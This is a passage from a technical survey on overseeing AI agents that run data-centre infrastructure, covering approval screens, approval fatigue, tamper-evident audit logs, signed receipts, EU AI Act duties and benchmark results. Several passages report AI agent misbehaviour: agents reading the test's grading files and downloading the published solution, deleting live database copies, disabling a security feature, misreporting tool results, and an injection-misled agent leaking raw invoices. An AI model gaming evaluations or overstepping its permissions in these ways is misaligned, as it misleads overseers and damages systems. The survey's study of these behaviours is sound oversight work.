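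Operations that need several reservations can deadlock. For example, one agent might hold space on host 3 while waiting for space on host 5, while another holds space on host 5 and waits for space on host 3. The companion paper *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) prevents this by having every operation acquire its reservations in the same order.

A reviewer may take an hour to approve a plan, and reserving capacity for that long keeps other work off the host. If the reservation waits until after approval, the capacity may be gone. CloudWeaver prepares each operation without holding its locks, then checks it again and takes the locks just before execution. An approval could work the same way if it stated the conditions under which it holds, such as "only if all three nodes are healthy". The gateway would test those conditions just before execution and send the plan back if they no longer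 held.

When a plan is returned to the agent, the agent may not have to start over. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes letting the model look through its own history and repeat only the actions that relied on outdated information. The revised plan would still need approval, because the reviewer approved a different one.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The evidence a reviewer needs is often missing from the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the request is harmful because of how the agent produced the file several steps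 earlier.

The step "Shut down host 7" looks harmless if the host is empty, but an earlier step may have put all three members of a database on one other host.

The researchers compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers using each. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
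|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The command, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

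Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Organizing it seems to help further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so the reorganized screen may make no difference. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whichever of the two screens they used.

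Even with the best screen, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Each reviewer made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful, so they didn't face the fatigue of real work. An engineer who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably do worse.

Still, the study gives a reasonable list of what to show: the user's original words, the exact command, its combined effect with earlier steps, and a way to check each statement. Developers want one more item. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that prompts should make clear whether an action is reversible. For host 7, an approval screen could look like this (the details are invented):

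```
Request:     cut power use tonight without interrupting any service
Command:     graceful shutdown of host 7, serial number K4417
Done so far: moved 5 VMs to hosts 2, 3 and 9
Effect:      11 hosts stay on; if host 3 also fails, no host has
             room for the orders database
To reverse:  power on, about 10 minutes; last restart 14 months ago
Unknown:     whether host 7 stores data for other hosts
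```

The gateway or another trusted program should write this text, because an agent that has misunderstood its task would repeat the misunderstanding in its description of the change. Hossain and colleagues built their screen on a monitor that records what the agent does and traces which files came from which sources. But the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations in a test with scripted cases, and a reviewer who trusts its summary might overlook them too.

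### Approval fatigue

Good approval screens help only if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get constant requests stop looking closely at what they approve. The best recent data on this comes from coding agents, which run commands on developers' computers.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. The company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

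Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a classifier that blocks actions it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 (89 per cent). People caught only 6 commands that it missed, so adding routine human approval would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic sells the product and published the results to justify making the automated check the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer responsible for a live cluster may be more careful. Still, with a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, an approval click is far from a reliable safeguard.

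Developers' own accounts support this. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent reported that they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent that they approve by default, and 33.6 per cent that they had become less careful over time. People tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, so the real figures may be worse. However, 76.6 per cent reported checking more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Their attention seems to be limited rather than absent, which is a reason to focus it on a few important requests.

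*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

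### Approving policies instead of single actions

If people can't review every action, they could approve rules in advance and let software apply them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue for this approach to code changes, because they expect AI to multiply the volume of changes by four or more. Reading each line would then lead to rubber-stamping, they say, so engineers should review designs, intentions and policies instead. Google's engineers already work with a closed set of standard repair classes, which Google Cloud lists as draining traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. A team can examine one class thoroughly when it isn't under time pressure, then allow it within fixed limits.

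Some evidence suggests that people consider whole plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. They may be rejecting plans because they find them clumsy rather than dangerous, but they do seem to be reading them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on policies. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action, another decided only on those a model had flagged, and the third set rules in advance for spending,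 sending, deleting and reading private data.

The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that reviewed each action individually. After adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points, with a range from 8.1 to 32.1. This was because most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent among participants who reviewed each action.

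The study does not explain why people approved more after writing rules. Having set a rule may have made them feel protected. The comparison is also imperfect, because the rule-writers saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back to them, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Unlike these participants, infrastructure teams can test a policy on last month's changes, have colleagues review it, and write it in exact terms such as host names and memory limits. But the study does show that a policy full of "ask" rules can fail to control what an agent does.

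A second problem is applying the rules correctly. Yan also built a program in which a language model sorted tools into categories such as "delete", so that one rule could cover many tools. Under a simulated "never" rule, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in the forbidden category. An infrastructure team can avoid much of this problem by listing the permitted operations by name and refusing everything else.

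A policy that wrongly permits shutdowns affects every host it covers, each time an agent uses it, whereas an engineer who wrongly approves one shutdown affects only one host. The permissive policy in the KedgeFlow test was a small example of this. A new policy should therefore be treated as cautiously as any other change to production, starting with a trial on a few hosts and an expiry date.

For emptying hosts, a workable policy could let agents migrate VMs unattended as long as a simulation passes and the migration stays within the disruption budgets. It could forbid forced power-offs and the deletion of backups, and require an engineer's approval only to shut down a host that has not recently passed a restart test. The engineer would then get perhaps one or two requests a night, few enough to read. Although Anthropic's results favour automation, it still recommends that people review high-stakes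 changes to production infrastructure.

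## What must logs and receipts contain for a later audit?

A gateway can tie an approval to a command. Months later, somebody may still ask who approved the shutdown of host 7, what information the agent had at the time and whether the right machine was shut down, and the answers will depend on what the software recorded.

An operation log lists, in time order, what people and agents requested, who approved it, which commands ran and what monitoring observed. A receipt covers one attempted operation and its reported result, with a signature if its origin must be provable. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes about its plan and reasons. The trace may contain the only explanation of why the agent picked host 7 over host 9, but it is the model's own account, whereas logs and receipts can come from the systems that handled the command.

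### A complete record of one power-off

For host 7, the full record could look like this (the details are invented):

```
operation     op-4182, attempt 1
request       "cut power use tonight without interrupting any service"
requested by  user m.lind, 21:40:05
agent         power-agent, instance 12, account svc-power
versions      model build 2026-09-14, tools v31, policy v9
action        ComputerSystem.Reset, GracefulShutdown
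target        host 7, serial number K4417
simulation    run 01:52:10 on data from 01:52:04; 11 hosts can carry
              the load; if host 3 fails, orders database has no room
checks        host 7 empty: yes (code)
              host 7 stores data for other hosts: no (code)
approval      ap-771, user r.osei, 01:58:30; this action and target,
              one use; used once
saved state   VM placement p-913, boot settings b-22
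sent          02:00:01 by gateway gw-2
reported      02:00:02, controller accepted the request
observed      02:03:47, controller reads "Off"
              02:04:00, rack meter reads 8 W (310 W before)
```

The log records the user's request word for word because agents shorten their own history to save space and can lose the user's conditions when they do. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which the programs that do this shortening kept on average only 17 per cent of users' constraints. A log that copied the agent's summary might read "cut power use tonight" and leave out the condition that the agent broke.

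Logs need to record versions because a provider can update a model, and a colleague can edit a tool's description, without changing either name. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore asks for identifiers of the model, its tool definitions and the controls around it, such as approval rules. Without these identifiers, an investigator can't tell whether the agent running today is the same version that made the mistake.

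Shah and Kathrotia propose a format in which each record includes how many times an approval has been used and whether ordinary code or a model performed each check. Investigators can use the second detail to decide where to look for prompt injection, since text in a log or ticket can mislead a model but doesn't affect code that compares two serial numbers.

The "reported" and "observed" lines are separate because the controller's acceptance shows only that it received a valid request. The rack meter is better evidence that host 7 powered off, because it measures electricity and is not involved in carrying out the command. If the reply had been lost, the gateway would have recorded the outcome as unknown, as He and Yu's gateway does.

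A gateway that can only add to its log can't fill in the result later, so it would write this record as several entries with the same operation number. It should write the entry for the command before issuing the command. If the gateway then crashes, the log at least shows that it was about to switch off host 7.

Refused requests need records too. The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires receipts for denied and deferred actions as well as allowed ones. Each receipt must include the policy that applied and the reason for the decision. If an agent tries to shut down six hosts without permission before it reaches host 7, the refusals may be the first sign that something is wrong.

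Many existing logs lack much of this information. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers ran stored agent logs through a program that checks for policy violations. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could not check rules such as "approval must come before shutdown" and could only flag risky types of action.

The record of a rollback should also list everything the operator restored, including the agent's own state. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, data left in a model server's memory after an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. An operator could return every VM to its old host, and the agent could still act on the cancelled plan.

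### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint $h_i$ of entry $i$ covers both its text $e_i$ and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $\|$ means that the software joins the two before hashing them. Here are three entries from the power-off, with invented fingerprints shortened to three characters:

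| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved: shut down host 7 | 000 | a41 |
| 2 | Sent: shut down host 7 | a41 | 7c2 |
| 3 | Observed: host 7 is off | 7c2 | e90 |

If somebody changes entry 2 to "host 8", its hash changes too, for example to 3d8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c2, so an auditor can detect the change by comparing the two.

But a person who can rewrite the whole file can also put 3d8 into entry 3 and recompute its hash, perhaps as 15f, which makes the chain consistent again. Signing each entry prevents this unless the person also has the signing key. Signatures don't help if somebody deletes entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 are still correctly signed and linked, and nothing in them shows that a third existed.

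Storing the newest hash where neither the log's owner nor the agent can change it fixes both problems. Anyone who has a copy of e90 can see that a chain ending in 15f or 7c2 isn't the original. If the gateway sends out the newest hash every minute, an attacker can remove at most about the last minute of entries unnoticed.

### Merkle trees and missing receipts

Checking one old entry in a hash chain means recomputing every later entry up to a trusted hash. With a million entries this is slow, and the auditor needs to see all of those entries, which may concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root remains. For four entries with fingerprints $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

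$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4)\big).$$

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the log's operator supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$. The auditor computes $h_3$ from the entry, combines it with these two values and compares the result with a trusted copy of $R$. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million needs about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

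This proves that an entry is in the log, but not that the auditor has received every relevant entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of a log operator that holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, all of which pass every check. To close this gap, the log operator could sign a statement that its answer is complete up to a given tree size, the auditor could download and search the whole log, or the software could send each receipt to several independent logs.

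### Who should sign a receipt?

A signature identifies the key that signed a receipt, so its value depends on who controls that key and what they were in a position to observe:

| Signer | What a valid receipt shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | This software recorded this action, and nobody has changed the record since. | That the action happened, or that the software recorded every action. |
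| The execution gateway | The gateway accepted this request, sent this command and received this reply. | That the target did what it reported, or that no command took another route. |
| The target system | The target received this request and reported this result. | Who approved it and why, or what the agent did elsewhere. |

All three assume that nobody has stolen the key. A thief could forge receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Figuera therefore proposes judging a receipt by when it entered a public log, since the thief can't change that time.

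Receipts from the agent's own software can still catch mistakes by the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for every tool call. If a tool returned three results and the model claims five, the receipt shows the error. The receipts also reveal calls that the model invented or left out of its report. They are no help if the software that signs them is faulty or an attacker controls it.

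Figuera compares seven other receipt schemes with his own, Sello. In six of them, the signing key belongs to the agent's platform or to a proxy or gateway on the operator's side. The seventh, Signet, is harder to classify because Figuera says its tool server signs responses with its own key, but his comparison table marks Signet as lacking signatures from the receiving side. The table warrants some caution because Figuera develops a competing project.

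In Sello, the service that receives the agent's call writes the receipt. It encrypts the contents so that only the agent's owner can read them, signs the encrypted receipt and publishes it in a public Merkle log. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output instead of the data, so its size stays at 467 bytes. On a laptop, the software took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. These times exclude network delay because Figuera used a simulated log running in the same program.

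The larger problem is that, according to Figuera, no services issue these receipts. Services have little reason to issue them for someone else's agent. When an agent powers off a host, the server's management controller receives the request, so the controller's manufacturer would have to add signing to the firmware. Management controllers usually keep their own event logs, and an operator can get much of the benefit now by copying those logs to separate storage, though without a signature from the controller.

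### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent runs inside a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to tools and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only a log that the framework itself writes.

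The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified on all 28 logs because the software had hashed the false entries correctly. A separate ledger exposed all 28. It recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that started and the files that changed.

Records can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, it rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs, and the resulting logs looked complete.

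Careful reading is a poor way to find such problems. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a panel of people to judge them. One model identified 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another identified 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the originals. The panel identified 37 per cent by majority vote.

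A program that compared the records with the outside ledger did much better. The researchers fixed its rules before testing it on 84 runs, where it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. This is stronger evidence than their previous test. In that test, the original rules flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the researchers reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records. All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the error rates may differ for infrastructure.

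The ledger can also contain a false record if the harness gives the model false information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result. The model traffic then matched the false record, but the ledger had also logged the test process's exit code, which revealed the discrepancy in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, the rack meter's readings would reveal the error if a faulty harness reported to the agent that host 7 was off.

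Reasoning traces can also be wrong even when the harness copies the model's words exactly. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design ordinary code writes every record. Similarly, Google requires agents to log their reasoning, while its control planes separately store the actions carried out.

An investigator should still read the trace. In Dai and colleagues' main tests, the three models identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the agent's record, compared with at most 17 per cent when they had only the finished code. If the trace contains "host 7 is empty", for example, the investigator knows to check the list of VMs from that minute.

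### Checking a claim against several logs

An operator may claim that a person approves every important action. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. Zhao narrows this to e-mails with attachments sent in March, each of which needs a prior approval that names its recipient and attachment. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log, and the logs lead to different findings for four e-mails:

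- For the first, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server recorded the approval four seconds before delivery. This e-mail followed the policy.
- The second has a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval. This one violation is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month.
- For the third, the server's log for that hour is lost. The result is undecidable, because a missing record doesn't prove a missing approval.
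- The fourth appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's log, although the agent's log is correctly signed and chained. Several people and programs use the account, so nobody can tell who sent the e-mail.

The machines' clocks also have to agree. If the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, the first e-mail would seem to have been delivered before the approval.

Zhao proves a limit on what an agent's log can establish by itself. For example, an auditor may need to check the claim that an agent sent only approved e-mails in March. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent an unapproved e-mail and not logged it. An auditor who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so a verdict that the claim is true would be wrong in the second. Signatures don't change this, because they verify in both cases.

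To audit power-offs, an operator therefore needs a record of every shutdown from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the management controllers' event logs. A program can then match each shutdown to an approval and each approved command to a shutdown. Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real system, but the argument about identical logs doesn't depend on one.

### What Kubernetes, AWS and the IETF provide

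In Kubernetes, the API server writes the audit records. According to the project's documentation, they show what happened, when, who started it and which object it affected, and the server can save them to files or send them to another system. When an agent drains a node, the record therefore comes from the server that handled the request, and the agent can't control its wording.

The Kubernetes API server checks each request against an ordered list of rules. The first matching rule determines whether the server logs nothing, the basic facts (who, when and which object), those facts and the request's content, or all of these and the response. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* gives the default level as "None", so a request that matches no rule leaves no record. If an early rule excludes a noisy monitoring account and somebody later runs an agent under that account, the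 log will omit everything the agent does. The log also omits out-of-band power commands, because they never reach the API server.

CloudTrail, which logs activity in Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, makes tampering with its logs detectable. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly digest file that lists the log files delivered in the past hour, their hashes and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with a private key, so customers can check the files but can't forge them. CloudTrail produces a digest even for an hour without activity, so a missing digest is noticeable. In a plain hash chain, somebody can remove the newest entries without leaving a gap.

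According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, turning on log file validation makes CloudTrail deliver digests but doesn't check them. Someone has to run the validation command, which works back through the chain of digests and reports any period it can't validate. The command checks files only where CloudTrail delivered them, so an operator who keeps a copy elsewhere needs a separate tool to check it.

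The digests also go into the customer's storage, in the same place as the logs. An agent with permission to delete files there could remove both, and an auditor would see that files were missing but would no longer have the records. An agent with permission to change the validation setting could switch off validation on 2 January and restore it on 10 January, leaving eight days of log files without digests. The gateway should deny agents both permissions.

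The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a broader project called SCITT. In that project, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes services where anyone can register a signed statement, such as one about where a piece of software came from. The companion draft *SCRAPI* (2026) defines the web requests for registering statements and obtaining receipts. A SCITT receipt proves that a service registered a statement, not that the statement is true, so a registered claim that host 7 was empty could still be false.

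According to Figuera, no draft from the SCITT working group covered AI agents' tool calls by May 2026. Another IETF draft, on the identity of AI agents, requires tamper-evident audit records. However, Zhao points out that the minimum fields for these records include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an e-mail. A power-off record with only those fields might not identify which host the agent tried to power off.

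### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Four of its articles bear on records and oversight:

- **Article 12** requires that a system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (trusting a machine too readily), override its output and stop it.
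- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A company that builds an agent for its own data centre would generally be both provider and deployer.

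Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introduction, such a component directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres do. An agent that moves VMs to save electricity probably does not meet this definition, but one that decides when to cut power to overheating racks could well meet it if the data centre counts as critical infrastructure. An operator who later gives the first agent control over emergency shutdowns would need to reassess whether it is high-risk.

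These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities have a separate rule. Before the amendment passed, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted a member of the European Parliament who called this exemption "a loophole". Operators often change an agent's model and tools, so they may have to decide repeatedly whether a change is significant.

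Meeting these rules wouldn't guarantee a useful audit. Zhao notes that Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim. The technical standards that might fill this gap were still drafts in September 2026. Keeping logs for six months can also be too short. Host 7 last restarted 14 months ago, so if a bad boot setting stops it from starting, the record of who changed that setting may be gone. An approver's name in a log also isn't evidence that the person understood the risk, which is what Article 14 is about.

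### Volume, privacy and records that nobody reads

Detailed logging takes storage and time. Receipts are small. At 467 bytes each, 100,000 a day would take up about 17 GB a year. Full transcripts are much larger. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and 2.78 times in the form they stored it. Auditing also increases the API server's memory use, according to the Kubernetes documentation. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking an action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a migration that takes a minute. An operator can save space by keeping full details of changes and only the basic facts of routine reads.

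Logs can also expose private data. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipts may retain sensitive content or identifiers that others can link, and calls for access controls, data minimization and limits on how long operators keep them. Replacing a name with its hash gives little protection if there are few possible names. With twelve hosts, for example, anyone can hash all twelve names and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash, which outsiders can't compute without a secret key. They keep the full text in a restricted store and put only its hash in the chain. An operator can then delete a customer's data from the store without breaking the chain, although nobody can check the deleted text afterwards.

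Logs should not contain passwords, because anyone who can read the log could then access the systems they protect. For Kubernetes Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys, KubeDojo's tutorial *Module 6.1* recommends recording only the basic facts of each read, so that the log shows who read a password but not the password itself. A gateway can similarly log the name of the credential it used instead of the credential itself.

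A harder objection is that nobody will read the records. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns an agent's session into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it, to make the records easier to review. The paper demonstrates this on data-analysis and coding work. But both people and models did poorly in *Hearsay*, which suggests leaving the first check to ordinary code. Every night, a program could compare the management controllers' power events with the gateway's approvals and send an engineer only the mismatches. The operator can test the program by deleting an approval from a copy of the log and seeing whether the program reports the mismatch.

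## How have agents fared in tests and on live systems?

Complete records would show an operator how often an agent succeeds and what it damages. So far, the most detailed counts come from test systems, where researchers break something on purpose, give an agent limited time to fix it and inspect the result. Reports from live systems are more realistic, but most come from companies describing their own agents or from customers describing an outage.

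### Repairs on test clusters and physical servers

InfraBench, which Gao and colleagues published in August 2026, has 12 tasks, such as reviving a hung database server, repairing a damaged disk array and installing a storage system. Each task runs in containers, on a cluster of VMs or on physical servers, depending on what it needs. The researchers tested 18 configurations, each of which pairs a coding agent, such as Claude Code, with a model. Every configuration had three attempts at each task, usually with 30 minutes per attempt and no human help.

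After each attempt, a program checked the state of the system. In most tasks, a check counts for more if few attempts passed it. If a share $p_c$ of all attempts passed check $c$, its weight is

$$w_c = (1 - p_c) + 0.1,$$

and the score is the total weight of the passed checks divided by the total weight of all checks. Suppose a task has seven easy checks, each of which 95 per cent of attempts passed, and one hard check that 10 per cent passed. The easy checks weigh 0.15 each and the hard one weighs 1. An agent that passes only the seven easy checks scores 1.05 out of 2.05, or about 51 per cent.

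The best configuration, Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5, had a mean score of 89.2 per cent, and the weakest had 45.5 per cent. Fable 5 completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly (77.8 per cent). Grok 4.5 in the Cursor agent completed 27 perfectly, which is too close to rank the two. Fable 5's results varied by task. It completed eight of the 12 tasks perfectly on all three attempts, had four perfect attempts out of six on two others, and never completed the last two perfectly. An operator would therefore learn more from an agent's results on a similar task than from its average.

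Price was a poor predictor of reliability. The 36 attempts with Fable 5 cost an estimated $57.82 in total, or about $1.60 each. The most expensive configuration, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, cost $193.93 and had a mean score of 72.1 per cent.

### Service restored, work unfinished

Gao and colleagues also sorted many of the checks by purpose and pooled results across all configurations. Agents passed 91.5 per cent of the functional checks, which test whether the service works again. They passed 80.9 per cent of the durability checks, which test whether the repair survives a restart, and 38.9 per cent of the cleanup checks, which look for leftovers such as old settings.

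A repair that does not last may be harder to notice than one that fails immediately. In one task, an agent could correct a server's live network settings without saving them, and the fault would return at the next restart, perhaps months later.

All 486 checks behind the cleanup figure come from two tasks, which limits how far it generalizes. One task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre that uses Pelican, software for sharing scientific data between sites. After engineers rebuilt a server, its identity no longer matched the central registry, and clients could not fetch data. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped, although the registry still held the old key. Others corrected the key but made another server unreachable. The better attempts restored the service but left a marker showing that the incident was still open.

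Only 1 of the 54 cleanup checks on this task passed. The agents could not see the checks, so the result may partly measure whether they knew an operator's unwritten rules. Operators could probably avoid some of these failures by including the cleanup steps in the request.

### Restoring power is the easy direction

One InfraBench task tested out-of-band power control on physical servers. All 54 attempts, across 18 configurations, succeeded. This is good evidence that current agents can use the commands, but it comes from a single task that the researchers rated as easy.

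The task was also to restore power to a server that was off and so had no running VMs to lose, which meant the agents did not have to decide whether a shutdown was safe. An agent that did this task perfectly could still switch off the wrong host, or one that the cluster needs as a spare. The benchmark does not test emptying a host by live migration either.

### Damage on the way to a repair

A working service at the end doesn't show what the agent did to get there. Gao and colleagues used a language model to screen the agents' command logs for dangerous actions. After review, 27 of the 16,511 recorded commands (0.16 per cent) remained flagged.

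Of the 27 flags, 22 were for inspecting the test's grading system. One configuration ran the grading script and read the score files, and another twice downloaded the published solution. The results include these attempts, so some scores may overstate the agents' skill at repair.

The other five flags concern the systems under repair. In tasks that used the distributed database Cassandra, agents deleted live copies of data or wiped a server to make it rejoin the cluster. During a storage installation on seven servers, agents switched off a security feature because one of its rules was in the way, although a narrower change to that rule would have been enough.

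The count of five harmful commands in 16,511 may be too low. Logs exist for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and one configuration has just one of its 36 logs, while another has three. The researchers also have no complete record of which commands the review cleared, so a command without a flag may have escaped the review.

The review seems to have missed the most common kind of damage. In one task, agents had to recover a database from its write-ahead log, the file that holds recent changes before the database merges them into its main file. Opening the database could start that merge and destroy the data needed for the recovery. Thirteen of the 18 configurations made this mistake in at least one attempt, yet only three of the review's flags were for destructive file operations.

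Opening a database to inspect it can make a later repair harder, yet an approval policy might well allow it as a read. Letting agents run any diagnostic command unattended is therefore less safe than it sounds. A gateway could prevent this problem by copying the files first and letting the agent inspect only the copy.

### Finding a fault among distractions

*SREGym* tests whether an agent can both find the cause of a failure and repair it. Its 90 problems run on live Kubernetes clusters with simulated user traffic. The agent reads measurements and logs, submits a diagnosis, and then repairs the system. A language model judges the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began. A program checks the repair on the running system.

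The researchers ran every problem both with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault. Every five minutes, the test software started two such disturbances, such as a program that crashed and recovered, and each lasted two minutes. Each agent had three runs per problem in both conditions:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Fault repaired | Both | Both, with noise |
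|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse. The agents tended to pursue the first odd thing they found, and some dismissed evidence of the real fault because it didn't fit their explanation. Noise also reduced the share of faults that STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired from 78.5 to 61.1 per cent, while Claude Code's repair rate hardly changed. STRATUS may have repaired fewer faults because unrelated alerts made it undo repairs that were working, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

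A live data centre always has some unrelated disturbances, so the results with noise are the better guide to everyday use. The models date from early 2026, and noise may affect newer ones less.

Sonnet 4.6 judged the diagnoses and also powered two of the four agents. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, it agreed with a human expert on 95. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a small bias towards the agents that used the same model. The repair scores don't depend on this judge.

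### The right repair for the wrong reason

In tests without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5 per cent of faults but correctly diagnosed and repaired only 54.8 per cent. So in almost a quarter of its runs, the repair worked even though the diagnosis was wrong. Agents sometimes matched a symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes tried one fix after another until the fault went away.

A repair that works for reasons the agent misunderstood is welcome during an outage but a problem in an audit, because the log would contain the right command next to a mistaken explanation. An engineer who trusted the explanation might look for the next fault in the wrong place. A team that gives an agent more autonomy because its repairs usually work should also know how often the agent misunderstood why they worked.

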